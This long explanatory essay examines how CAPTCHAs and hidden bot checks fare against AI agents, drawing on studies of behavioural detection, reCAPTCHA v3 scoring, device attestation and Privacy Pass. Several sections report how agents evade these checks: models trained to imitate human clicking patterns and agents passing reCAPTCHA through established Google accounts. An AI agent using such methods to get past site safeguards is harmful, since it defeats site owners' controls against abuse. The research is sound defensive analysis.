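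For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a small game studio. Each test is a game on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Human designers made each game and tried to keep it unlike the others. They took it as a sign that two games were too similar if one short program could solve both. The games used for official scores stay private. People could solve every game, but in March 2026 the best models scored below 1%.

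People's lead over machines on these puzzles lasted less than six months. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on July 9, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on July 24 and GPT-6 at 99.95% on September 2. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

Those top scores depend on the test setup. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Another setup, adapted to the provider's own software, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the first and 99.9% on the second. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quotes a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score is the relevant one for a website because a bot's operator would use whichever setup worked best.

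Systems from outside the leading companies also have this ability. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition. The system used an open-weight model and ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The competition's games and rules differ from those behind OpenAI's scores, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

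ARC-AGI-3 would have made a poor CAPTCHA even in March. Designers allowed up to 20 minutes for a game, and a studio can't make new games by hand fast enough for a site with a million visitors. The claim that people can solve every game is also weaker than it sounds. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept a puzzle if at least two of its test-takers had solved it, but a CAPTCHA only works if nearly every visitor can solve nearly every puzzle.

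### Paying people to solve puzzles

Even if someone invented a puzzle that every person could pass and no program ever could, bot operators could still pay people to solve it. When a bot encounters a puzzle, it sends it to a service, a worker solves it, and the bot continues with the answer. Searles and colleagues call the workplaces behind these services CAPTCHA farms and describe them as "sweatshop-like". The trade is established enough that Bursztein and colleagues, in an earlier study of solving times, recruited people through an underground solving service as well as through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

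Even a perfect puzzle can't stop a bot operator who pays a worker to solve it. The puzzle can show that a person is acting now, but not that the same person will be using the account a second later. Setting ten puzzles instead of one makes the operator's bill ten times as large, but the worker still passes them all. Tight time limits don't help much, because the worker has had more practice than the ordinary visitor. *Dazed & Confused* found that people were 35% slower on their first reCAPTCHA than on their tenth.

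The price of a human solution depends on how long the puzzle takes and what the worker earns. Someone who takes 15 seconds per puzzle can solve 240 an hour, which pays $1.20 at half a cent each, so the trade depends on very cheap labour. Searles and colleagues paid their participants about $8 an hour, and at that rate one 15-second puzzle would cost 3.3 cents. A site can raise the price by choosing slower puzzles, but its real visitors then lose the same extra time.

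Programs now compete with these workers. Salman and Bicakci list two solvers built on commercial language models, Halligan, which costs $2.40 per 100 puzzles to run, and OEDIPUS, which costs $3 to $13. Solvers that run on the operator's own computer have no fee per puzzle. If workers earn as little as half a cent a puzzle, or 50 cents per 100, a person may still have been cheaper than either commercial solver, which would explain why hired solving survived long after programs could read distorted text.

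### What puzzles cost everyone else

Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use on popular sites. They set the results beside the best published figures for programs:

| Puzzle | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Programs' time (seconds) | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
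| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison between people and programs is rough because the figures for programs come from separate papers. For distorted text, "accuracy" means how often people agreed on the answer, and ignoring capitalization raised agreement by about 20 percentage points. Even so, in 2023 programs were more accurate than people wherever the study had both figures. A site that admitted visitors solely for answering one of these puzzles correctly would have turned away a larger share of people than of the best programs.

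Solving times vary with the setting, the type of puzzle and the solver's age. People who met the puzzles while filling in an account form took 27% longer on average than people who had agreed only to solve puzzles. In the larger real-world study behind *Dazed & Confused*, reCAPTCHA's checkbox took 1.85 seconds and its images took 10.4. Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

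In a follow-up experiment, participants faced ten CAPTCHAs in a row for a small payment, and 174 of 574 left before finishing. Those who believed they were testing account forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. A shop with only one puzzle at its checkout would lose a smaller share of its customers, but the experiment also leaves out people who dislike CAPTCHAs too much to join a study of them.

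These puzzles are hardest for blind visitors. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged at the start that people's success would depend on their language and senses, and gave colour-blindness as an example. Sites usually offer an audio version of visual puzzles, in which the visitor types what a distorted voice reads out. Bursztein and colleagues found that audio puzzles took people 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for distorted text. Audio puzzles can also be easier for programs to solve. Plesner and colleagues cite an early attack that solved up to 71% of audio CAPTCHAs, and report that reCAPTCHA now limits how many a visitor can solve.

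If a site offers two puzzles, a bot can pick the easier one, so the whole check is only as strong as the accessible version. If the site makes the audio harder or limits access to it, the people who depend on it have more trouble getting through. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* notes that critics regard the puzzles as discriminatory for this reason. The newer spatial puzzles make the problem worse, since all of TuringSpace's depend on seeing a scene, and a spoken description of the sofa and the corridor would give away much of the answer.

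### A test that machines pass

AI progress widens one kind of gap between people and machines, the gap in speed. *aCAPTCHA*, the scheme for admitting agents and keeping people out, gives each visitor three linked technical texts, one after another, and allows 15 seconds to read each one and answer a question about it. The average text is 682 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and *aCAPTCHA* calculates that a fast reader and typist would need at least 148 seconds.

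The test run used Claude Code with the Claude Opus 4.6 model, which took a median of 7.1 seconds per text. In 18 of 20 sessions, it answered every question it reached within the time limit. It did not always answer correctly, and a mistake ended the session. The agent reached only 47 of the 60 questions, so at least seven sessions must have stopped before the third text. It therefore looks less reliable than the timing results suggest. No people took the test. The paper estimates their times from published reading and typing speeds, and the estimate is believable given the tenfold difference between the time limit and the calculated minimum.

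The paper argues that this gap will keep growing because models get faster while human reading speed stays the same. That seems right, but it doesn't help a site that wants to admit only people. The site can't reverse the test and admit whoever fails, since any program can give a wrong answer or wait two minutes on purpose. A test can only prove that a visitor has an ability, so a site that wants to recognise people by a puzzle needs one that people can solve and machines can't.

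A person can have an agent take the *aCAPTCHA* test for them, just as a bot can have a person solve a picture puzzle.

### Does every gap close?

There is a fairly strong case that machines will eventually solve any puzzle that most people can. A CAPTCHA has to be easy enough for almost everyone, including people who are old, tired or new to the language, so designers can't keep making it harder. Plesner told Live Science that a puzzle that takes a doctorate in mathematics is "not very useful". Machines can keep improving, and because the puzzles are marked automatically, developers can train machines on whatever the designers choose. Von Ahn and colleagues themselves wrote that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually.

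They answered that a CAPTCHA only has to work today. Encryption may have to protect a message for decades, but a puzzle is no longer needed once the visitor has signed up. If a program learns to solve it, the site can switch to another kind, and the accounts it has already checked remain as trustworthy as before. This was a good answer when each kind lasted for years. Distorted text worked in some form for more than a decade, whereas AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% between March and September. Designers would now have to find a new human ability to test every few months, and check that people of all ages have it.

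A second objection is that a defence only has to make attacks expensive, even if bots can beat it. Whether that is enough depends on what the bot's operator stands to gain. At Halligan's price of 2.4 cents per puzzle, one puzzle per page would stop someone who wants to copy a million pages worth a hundredth of a cent each, because he would have to spend $24,000 to gain $100. Someone who wants 30 pairs of limited-edition shoes, to resell at a profit of $50 each, would spend 72 cents to make $1,500. Puzzles therefore protect things that are worth little each and that bots want in bulk. They also stop crude scripts whose owners haven't added a solver, and a small site with an unusual puzzle may be left alone because nobody finds it worth attacking.

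But image puzzles also take up real visitors' time. A person spends 15 seconds on one, which at $8 an hour is worth 3.3 cents, more than Halligan's operator would spend on the same puzzle. The price of machine solving is also likely to fall as models get cheaper, while the value of the visitor's time will not.

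## How a visitor moves, clicks and makes mistakes

Programs now solve most of the puzzles meant to block them, so a record of how a visitor reached the answer may be more useful to a site than the answer itself. Suppose two visitors both pick out the three motorcycles in a grid of nine photographs. One clicks them in reading order, while the other starts at the bottom, selects a bicycle by mistake, deselects it and works upwards. Their answers are identical, but a record of how they reached them might distinguish the two visitors.

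### From clicks to a verdict

A script on a web page can log every pointer movement, key press and scroll, with times in milliseconds. The log shows the order of the clicks, the path of a drag, the rhythm of the typing and how often the visitor corrects a mistake.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) collected such logs from 56 students and seven AI agents as they all booked a flight, shopped and used a forum on a test site. The students moved the pointer across the screen, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some agents pasted their text, and the others typed with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

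Software first reduces the log of a visit to a list of numbers, called features, such as the average gap between keystrokes. Researchers then train a classifier on visits they know came from bots or humans. A common choice is a random forest, which consists of a few hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the trees' combined results give the visit a score between 0 (bot) and 1 (human).

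The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well such scores separate the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher than a randomly chosen bot. Suppose three people score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bots score 0.6 and 0.2. The person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

A classifier can do very well on the tasks it was trained on and much worse on others. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria scored theirs by F1, which combines how many members of each group the classifier finds with how many of its labels are right. Using behaviour alone, the classifier scored 0.999 on familiar tasks and between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task left out of its training. It had to identify the specific agent as well as tell agents from humans, so some of its errors confused one agent with another. Even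 on familiar tasks, it needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best accuracy, which is longer than many people spend at a checkout.

### Thirty tasks from psychology

*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious test of this approach. Three of its four authors have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Roundtable, which sells this kind of detection under the name Proof of Human.

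The study used 30 tasks, mostly classics of cognitive psychology, each taking less than a minute. Psychologists know a lot about the mistakes people make on them. When people repeat a list of digits, for example, they tend to remember the ends better than the middle, and they sometimes swap adjacent digits. The final data came from 97 people and from 50 runs each by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received screenshots and replied with actions, which separate software carried out in the browser.

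People and models did equally well on image CAPTCHAs (*t*(98) = −0.29, *p* = 0.77). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 77% of the time. But people and models differed in the order of their clicks, how often they changed direction across the grid and how many extra squares they selected.

The models matched people's scores on 13 of the 30 tasks. On those 13, a classifier that saw only the scores had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. With the process features, it reached 0.88.

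An AUC of 0.88 is strong evidence of a difference between people and bots, but a detector with that score would give a website only limited protection. If the scores of people and bots follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC that turns away 5% of people still admits about half the bots. In the earlier sign-up example, bots that passed at that rate took 83% of the new accounts. Combining tasks should help, though a detector that Rmus and colleagues built from three tasks reached an AUC of only 0.89 against a wider set of models.

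The contrast between process and output is also less sharp than the title suggests. When the task is to predict the next item in a sequence, the process features are accuracy at each of five difficulty levels and the slope across them, so part of the improvement comes from recording the answers in more detail.

### Right answers with the wrong trace

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), took a more direct approach and made the trace of actions part of the test. They gave eight models ten families of CAPTCHA. In eight of the families, they also ran a version in which a correct answer counted only if the recorded actions supported it. A slider had to move without sudden jumps. Clicks could not all land at nearly the same offset from the centres of their targets. Each move on a board had to be legal, and in some puzzles the visitor failed by repeating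 the same wrong sequence.

The table compares the two versions on the same eight families. The three models left out scored below 3% once the trace counted.

| | Only the answer counted | The trace also had to be valid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 5.0% |

The size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 restored scrambled pictures 96.5% of the time when only the answer counted, but never when the trace counted too. Gemini 3.1 Pro rearranged the pieces on a board about equally well in both versions. Song and colleagues give no pass rate for people, so the table doesn't show how far the models were from human performance. The newest models in the table date from early 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger ones, so today's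 best scores are probably higher.

Some of these failures may have little to do with the model. In a typical agent, the model decides what to click, and separate automation software does the clicking. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude using a browser through such software. Three of the study's four classifiers for separating people from bots classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. With agents added as a third category, the classifiers identified every session, because the software did not produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. But the people in the data were solving CAPTCHAs while Claude filled in forms and read Wikipedia, so the perfect score may partly reflect the different tasks.

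*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on software. Its classifier used clicks and timing to identify which of 14 models was driving an agent, with F1 scores of up to 96% for individual models. The classifier did little better than chance on agents that ran the same models with different software. Behavior that seems characteristic of a model can therefore come largely from the software that controls its mouse.

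### Is capability separate from humanness?

Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness* argues that people and models differ in more than their software. People have limited attention and memory, learn from a small part of what they encounter, and often have to decide quickly. Language models learn from billions of texts and process a whole prompt in parallel. More computing power relaxes a model's limits without giving it human ones, so Roundtable expects AI to become less humanlike as it improves.

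Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* reports that the leading models behaved less like people than smaller models did. The comparison uses three of the 30 tasks. In the first, the player uncovers numbers at a cost before choosing between two rows. In the second, the player draws from four decks with different risks. In the third, the player works out a hidden rule for sorting cards. The figures below are average distances from human behaviour in standard deviations, so a lower figure means more humanlike behaviour.

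| | Uncovering numbers | Four decks | Sorting cards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |
| Centaur (70 billion parameters) | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The averages fit the claim, but each of the three leading models was more humanlike than the small Qwen model on one of the tasks. Claude's poor average comes mostly from the four-deck task. Roundtable counts Centaur among the smaller models, but Centaur has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 10.7 million decisions that people made in experiments. Its result is therefore evidence for the effect of that training rather than of size.

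Larger models weren't consistently better at fooling the detector either. Without extra training, the smallest Qwen model passed as human in 7% of runs, one about 20 times its size in 3%, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in 18%.

The weaker claim, that a model can be capable without being humanlike, has much better support. Models equalled people's scores while behaving differently, and the best solver in HLL came third once the trace counted. But this difference gives a website little lasting protection, because if capability and humanlike behaviour are separate, a developer can add humanlike behaviour to a capable agent without making it worse at its job. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and Yu (2026) report doing this for agents that operate phones. Detectors easily recognised the unmodified agents by their touch movements, but the agents could be made much more humanlike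 without performing their tasks any worse.

### When imitation becomes the goal

Rmus and colleagues trained five open models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, to behave like people, using the same three tasks. One method trained the models to predict each choice a person had made. The other added a penalty for every process feature that differed from the human average. The table shows how often the detector classified the results as human.

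| What the detector examined | Trained on people's choices | Also trained on process features |
|---|---|---|
| The features used in training | 42% | 66% |
| Other features of the same task | 34% | 39% |
| A task the model had not trained on | 17% | 20% |

When the models had full knowledge of the features, the gap between some of them and people nearly vanished. The smallest model's average distance from people fell to 0.06 standard deviations, and the largest passed as human in 90.5% of runs. Most of the gap returned on a new task. Roundtable concludes that the method is robust as long as the AI doesn't know how it will be evaluated.

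That condition is hard to meet on an ordinary website. A shop's checkout asks for the same actions every day, so a bot's operator can train on the right task, even if he has to guess which features the detector uses, and can learn from which of his bots get blocked. His bots only need to imitate how people behave at that checkout. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, he has a 59% chance of at least one success in four attempts.

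A site could keep inventing new tasks, as Rmus and colleagues suggest. These would be harder for attackers than the endless puzzles from generators like TuringSpace, because a program can check an answer but can't work out how people would behave on a task nobody has tried. The site wouldn't know either, so it would have to collect human behaviour on each new task before the task was useful. The students' results suggest that a detector built for an old task won't transfer well.

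Broader training may also generalize better than these narrow experiments suggest. Centaur passed as human in 44% of runs without any training against this detector, and in 43% on the features that Rmus and colleagues had held back from the other models. More data on human behavior could plausibly produce a general imitator. Criminals have a reason to build one, and so do developers of honest shopping assistants, who want websites to stop blocking their products.

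The newest evidence on mouse movement and typing on real pages comes from *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026). Published detectors accepted learned imitations of people as human. Detectors retrained on those imitations regained some ability to tell the two apart, and the timing between actions still differed from people's. A defender can therefore partly catch up, but needs examples of the new imitation first.

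A bot can hand a puzzle to a paid worker for 15 seconds and then carry on alone. Recording behaviour throughout the visit makes this old trick more expensive, because the worker has to stay until the end. The site will also detect when a real customer hands her shopping over to an assistant, and must then decide whether to allow it.

### People who move differently

A detector learns what human behavior looks like from the people in its training data, who are seldom representative of a site's visitors. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria studied only undergraduates. Nilforushan and colleagues measured a false rejection rate of 2.58% on records from the same undergraduates, and acknowledge that this data doesn't cover mobile browsers, privacy extensions or assistive tools. If one visitor in 100 navigates by keyboard, a random sample of 56 people has a 57% chance of including no keyboard users.

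Some of these visitors leave traces much like an agent's. They include blind visitors who never move a mouse, and people who enter text without typing it, by dictating a message or letting a password manager fill in a form. Choudhary and colleagues found that how often the mouse moved and how often the pointer jumped straight to a click were enough to catch every agent in their data. A site that relied on those two features would probably also flag many people who navigate by keyboard.

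The effect of a tremor is harder to predict. A shaking hand makes irregular paths, overshoots its target and sometimes clicks twice. A detector that checks for unnatural smoothness might accept these movements, but one trained on young students' movements might reject them as unlike any in its data. HLL's rule against repeating a wrong sequence could also count against someone who keeps missing the same small square.

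A person who fails a visible puzzle knows it and can try again. Behavioural checks usually run unseen, so a person they reject may see only a page that won't load or an order that won't go through, with no sign of what to correct. The site could respond to a low score with a different check instead of a refusal, but bots would get that second chance too.

### What the recordings reveal

The logs that expose a bot also reveal a lot about people. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected theirs with a small script that ran in the background of ordinary pages and recorded where each click landed, how far each scroll went and when each key went down. A log of which keys were pressed would include anything a visitor typed but deleted before sending.

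Typing rhythm can also identify individuals. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria took their two main typing measures, the time between keystrokes and how long each key is held down, from research on recognising people by how they type. A site that collects these measures only to check whether a visitor is human could also use them to recognise the same person under another name.

Psychological tasks are even more intrusive. The digit list in Rmus and colleagues' battery comes from a standard intelligence test, and the task of uncovering numbers comes from a study of impulsivity in current and former drug users. Another task measures how much money someone will give up to be paid sooner. A shop that used these tasks to keep bots out would also collect clues about its customers' memory, patience and appetite for risk, which an insurer or a lender might want.

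The shop could avoid holding this data by running the detector on the visitor's device and receiving only the score. But a bot's operator controls his own device and could send any score.

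## What the browser, the account and the phone vouch for

Google's reCAPTCHA v3, the most widely used hidden check, scores visitors without showing them a puzzle. A shop adds Google's script to its pages, and the script sends Google information about each visitor's browser and behaviour. When the visitor clicks "buy", the shop's server requests a risk score from Google, from 0.0 for a visit that is very likely a bot to 1.0 for one that is very likely legitimate. Because Google works out the score, a bot's operator can't simply send a false one. The operator can still feed the script false information, so a good check has to rely on things that are hard to fake.

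Google doesn't publish the formula for its score, but *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet*, by Google engineer Roy (2026), describes the models that contribute to it. Some assess the reputation of the identifiers a device presents. Others analyse the device itself or how the visitor uses the page. Slower models analyse behaviour over many sessions, and Google trains faster ones to reproduce their results because checkouts need a quick response. The score can therefore depend on what the same visitor did on earlier visits.

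Turnstile, Cloudflare's rival product, tests whether the browser has the features and quirks of a real one, looks for signs of human behaviour, and sets small computations that take one visitor's device almost no work but add up for someone sending millions of requests. Depending on the site's settings, the visitor may see a checkbox or nothing.

Site owners like hidden checks because puzzles drive customers away. Google's product manager says "Friction kills conversion" in Zhen (2026), *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, looked for four common bot checks on the front pages of 350,174 popular websites. They found at least one on 35,786 sites, and 67% of those used reCAPTCHA v3. The true number is higher, since many sites have checks only on login or sign-up pages. A site that loads reCAPTCHA v3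 may not act on the score it returns.

### From a score to a decision

The site has to choose a cutoff score. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* guide suggests starting at 0.5. In an example from Google Cloud's *Configure challenge policies*, users see a puzzle if they score below 0.5 when logging in or below 0.7 when signing up.

The right cutoff depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the score is well calibrated, so that three in ten visits scoring 0.3 are legitimate. (Roy describes a correction step meant to bring scores closer to this ideal.) If letting in a bot costs the site *B* and refusing a person costs it *P*, the site should refuse a visit with score *s* when (1 − *s*) × *B* is greater than *s* × *P*, which means when

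*s* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *P*).

A shop that loses $1 on each fake account it lets in and $19 on each customer it turns away should refuse only visits that score below 0.05. The suggested threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes cost the same.

Google advises sites to act on low scores in the background instead of refusing visits, for example by asking for an emailed code at login or sending a risky comment to a moderator. If an emailed code stopped every bot and cost the shop only 50 cents in lost business for each real person who had to enter one, the best cutoff would rise from 0.05 to 0.67.

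The scores are also coarser than they look. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, a site that hasn't added a billing account receives only the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, so a cutoff of 0.4 has the same effect as one of 0.6. Adjusting the cutoff also doesn't help someone Google places at the bottom of the scale. rCAPTCHA's *reCAPTCHA v3 Score Always 0.1*, from a competing vendor, cites a long-running complaint about legitimate visitors stuck at 0.1 with no explanation. A site that turns these visitors away may notice only that fewer people are filling in its contact form.

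### What the established account changed

Broken Gates is the best recent test of these checks against real bots. Ousat and colleagues, at Florida International University, built seven login pages and protected them with different settings of reCAPTCHA v2, reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha and Turnstile. They ran the tests live because a hidden check leaves no puzzle to save and study later.

The researchers first hired seven services that solve puzzles for a fee, and gave each one 100 attempts at every check it supported. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time, and the six that supported Turnstile always passed it too. Only two supported hCaptcha. Both always passed its easy version, but one passed the hard version only 58% of the time. On reCAPTCHA v3, three services never scored above 0.5, while the best did so in 63% of attempts. The average was 23%.

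A site accepts a puzzle's solution no matter who solved it, so a bot can send the puzzle to a solving service. reCAPTCHA v3 scores the visit instead, and a service working on its own machines has little of the history that Google looks for. But removing the puzzle isn't enough to stop these services, since they can get past Turnstile, which usually has no puzzle.

The study covered eight agents. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant, declined to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication, so its results don't show what it could have done. Among the agents tested as sold, only NanoBrowser consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. It runs as an extension inside a person's ordinary Chrome browser, signed in to that person's Google account.

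To find out why, Ousat and colleagues tested four agents they could run themselves, changing only the browser. Each agent tried each combination 20 times. With each combination, an agent got in either at least 18 times or not at all, so the table counts the agents that got in.

| | Automation browser | Chrome, private window | Chrome, new account | Chrome, established account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
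| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Turnstile, invisible | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The reCAPTCHA v3 result depended on whether the agent had an established account and a well-used browser. With both, scores rose from 0.1 to between 0.7 and 1.0, and the few remaining failures came from agents that didn't finish the form. The account made no difference to the Turnstile result, which depended on whether the browser was genuine and how the agent's software produced its clicks.

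The choice of language model made no difference to the score. Two of the agents, tested with four models, completed 710 logins in a further 800 attempts, and every login scored at least 0.9. Earlier researchers had raised their reCAPTCHA v3 scores by training programs to move the mouse like a person, but these agents had no such training.

The study doesn't report scores for people using the same four browsers, which would have been a useful comparison. If a person in a private window also scores 0.1, the check is detecting a missing history rather than a bot, and it will turn away people who clear their cookies or have just bought their first computer. The test pages also had little traffic, and Google warns that its scores are less reliable on such sites, so a busy shop might see a less perfect split.

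### If everyone has it, so can an attacker

Ousat and colleagues conclude that a hidden check burdens an attacker only at the start. The check has to trust something that ordinary visitors already have, or it would inconvenience them as much as a puzzle does. An attacker can acquire the same thing and reuse it on every later attempt.

This is convincing about a single account, but an attacker may need many accounts or have to keep replacing them. His cost per action is the price of an account divided by the number of actions it performs before losing its good standing. Suppose an established account costs $5. If it copies 5,000 pages before losing that standing, each page costs a tenth of a cent. If it lasts for only ten fake reviews, each review costs 50 cents. The logins in Broken Gates hurt nobody, so no site had a reason to report the account, and reusing it seemed to cost nothing. Real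 sites can tell Google which visits turned out to be abusive, and Roy explains that Google's slower models learn from those reports.

The useful signals are those as hard or expensive to obtain for each additional account as for the first. Account age is a weak signal by this standard. An operator must wait a year for a year-old account, but can age a thousand accounts in that same year.

The standard reply from reCAPTCHA v3 gives the shop a score, a time and the name of the site, but nothing that identifies the browser. If one trusted browser places thirty orders for the limited-edition shoes, the shop may receive thirty high scores. Google could notice the repetition, and one of its reason codes flags unusually heavy traffic from one source, but the shop can't enforce its one-pair rule with the score alone.

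Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to something that an attacker can't move from one browser to another, such as a physical device.

### How a device proves that it is genuine

Device attestation is a signed statement from a device's maker or operating system that the device is genuine. It relies on a secret key in an isolated part of the processor, which Apple calls the Secure Enclave. The key can sign statements, but neither the owner nor any app can read or copy it.

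To check a phone, a website sends it a new random number. The protected part of the phone signs a message containing that number and some facts about the device, such as whether it runs approved software. The site, or the phone's maker on its behalf, checks the signature against a certificate for the phone's signing key. An attacker who records the message can't reuse it on the next visit, because the site will send a different number.

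Android apps can use Google's Play Integrity service, which Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes as a way to check that a request comes from a genuine app on a "genuine and certified Android device". However, GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, warns in its developer guide that Play Integrity passes some phones whose built-in attestation is broken.

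Attestation makes credentials much harder to copy. A bot operator can sign in to one Google account on many computers, but he can't put one phone's key into another phone. If a site blocks the phone, he has to buy a new one.

It also creates a privacy problem. If a phone signed every request with the same key, websites could recognise the phone and compare records to track its owner across the web.

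### Signing a token without seeing it

Privacy Pass is a standard designed to prevent that. *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023), a draft from the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, divides the work between the phone, the website, an attester and an issuer. The attester checks the device, and the issuer signs a token for devices that pass.

1. The shop asks the phone for a token from an issuer that the shop trusts.
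2. The phone proves to the attester that it is genuine.
3. The attester confirms this to the issuer, and the issuer signs a token without seeing it.
4. The phone gives the token to the shop, and the shop checks the issuer's signature.

The third step uses a blind signature. hCaptcha, whose puzzle service accepts these tokens, says the method is RSA blinding. An example with small numbers shows how it works. All the arithmetic is "modulo 33", which means that only the remainder after dividing by 33 counts. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, here the 7th. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number.

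Say the phone's token is the number 5. The phone picks a random number, 2, and disguises the token by multiplying it by 2³, which gives 40, or 7 modulo 33. The issuer receives the 7 and returns 7⁷, which is 28 modulo 33. The phone divides by its random number and gets 14, which is what the issuer would have produced by signing 5 directly. The shop can check this by computing 14³, which is 2,744, or 5 modulo 33.

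The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the shop only 5 and 14. Even if they shared these numbers, they couldn't tell which request produced the token, because some random number would connect any token to any request. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the issuer's secret.

The mathematics protects people's privacy only if nothing else tells them apart. If an issuer used a different key for each phone, the key would identify the phone. The IETF standard lists differences in issuers' keys as a privacy risk, along with clues from outside the protocol, such as timing.

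Apple put the idea to use in 2022 with Private Access Tokens, which an iPhone or Mac can obtain in the background while its owner browses. In *Private Access Tokens*, Tatoris and Guerreiro announced for Cloudflare that the tokens would remove nearly all CAPTCHAs for people with supported devices, who could now "prove they're human".

The tokens don't quite prove that. According to the technical blog Educated Guesswork, Apple checks that the hardware is its own, that the owner's iCloud account is in good standing and, optionally, that the device isn't asking for too many tokens. Somebody may have unlocked the phone that morning, but it can meet these conditions with nobody holding it. Cloudflare now treats Privacy Pass as one signal among others in its bot products, which matches what the tokens can prove more closely than the announcement did.

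*Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)*, by Prosopo, another vendor of bot checks, reports that Cloudflare and the teams behind Chrome, Edge and Firefox announced a successor in June 2026. They have not yet decided who should issue the tokens or who should govern them.

### Google's QR code

On April 22, 2026, Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product called Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which also measures visits from AI agents. The product includes a new challenge for suspicious visits. A visitor on a laptop scans a QR code with a phone, which carries out the check in a protected part of its hardware. Android phones need a recent version of Google Play services, while iPhones use a small app that opens without installation.

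Google argues that automation and click farms can get past picture puzzles, but that an attack is harder to scale if it needs a second, physical device. In the announcement, Zhen calls the challenge "AI-resistant" and says its design makes automated fraud "economically unviable". Zhen also reports that the wider product has cut account takeovers by 51% on average, but attributes this to the product's ability to follow a customer from registration to payment, so the figure isn't evidence about the QR code.

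The best-known objection comes from Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, a change to web standards under which a computer would report its hardware and software to the sites it visited. Sites could have refused to serve people who blocked adverts or who used an add-on to make pages readable despite poor sight. Public anger ended the proposal. Doctorow regards the QR check as the same idea, because it would let sites turn away people whose phones run versions of Android that Google hasn't approved. People often choose those versions to stop Google from collecting their data.

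The 2023 proposal concerned the machine on which a person was browsing, and it could have applied to every page. With the QR code, Google checks a phone instead, and only when it already finds the visitor suspicious, so blocking adverts on the laptop needn't affect the result. But EFF's objection about control applies to both schemes. Whoever decides which phones count as genuine also decides who can pass the check, and Google makes one of the two main phone operating systems.

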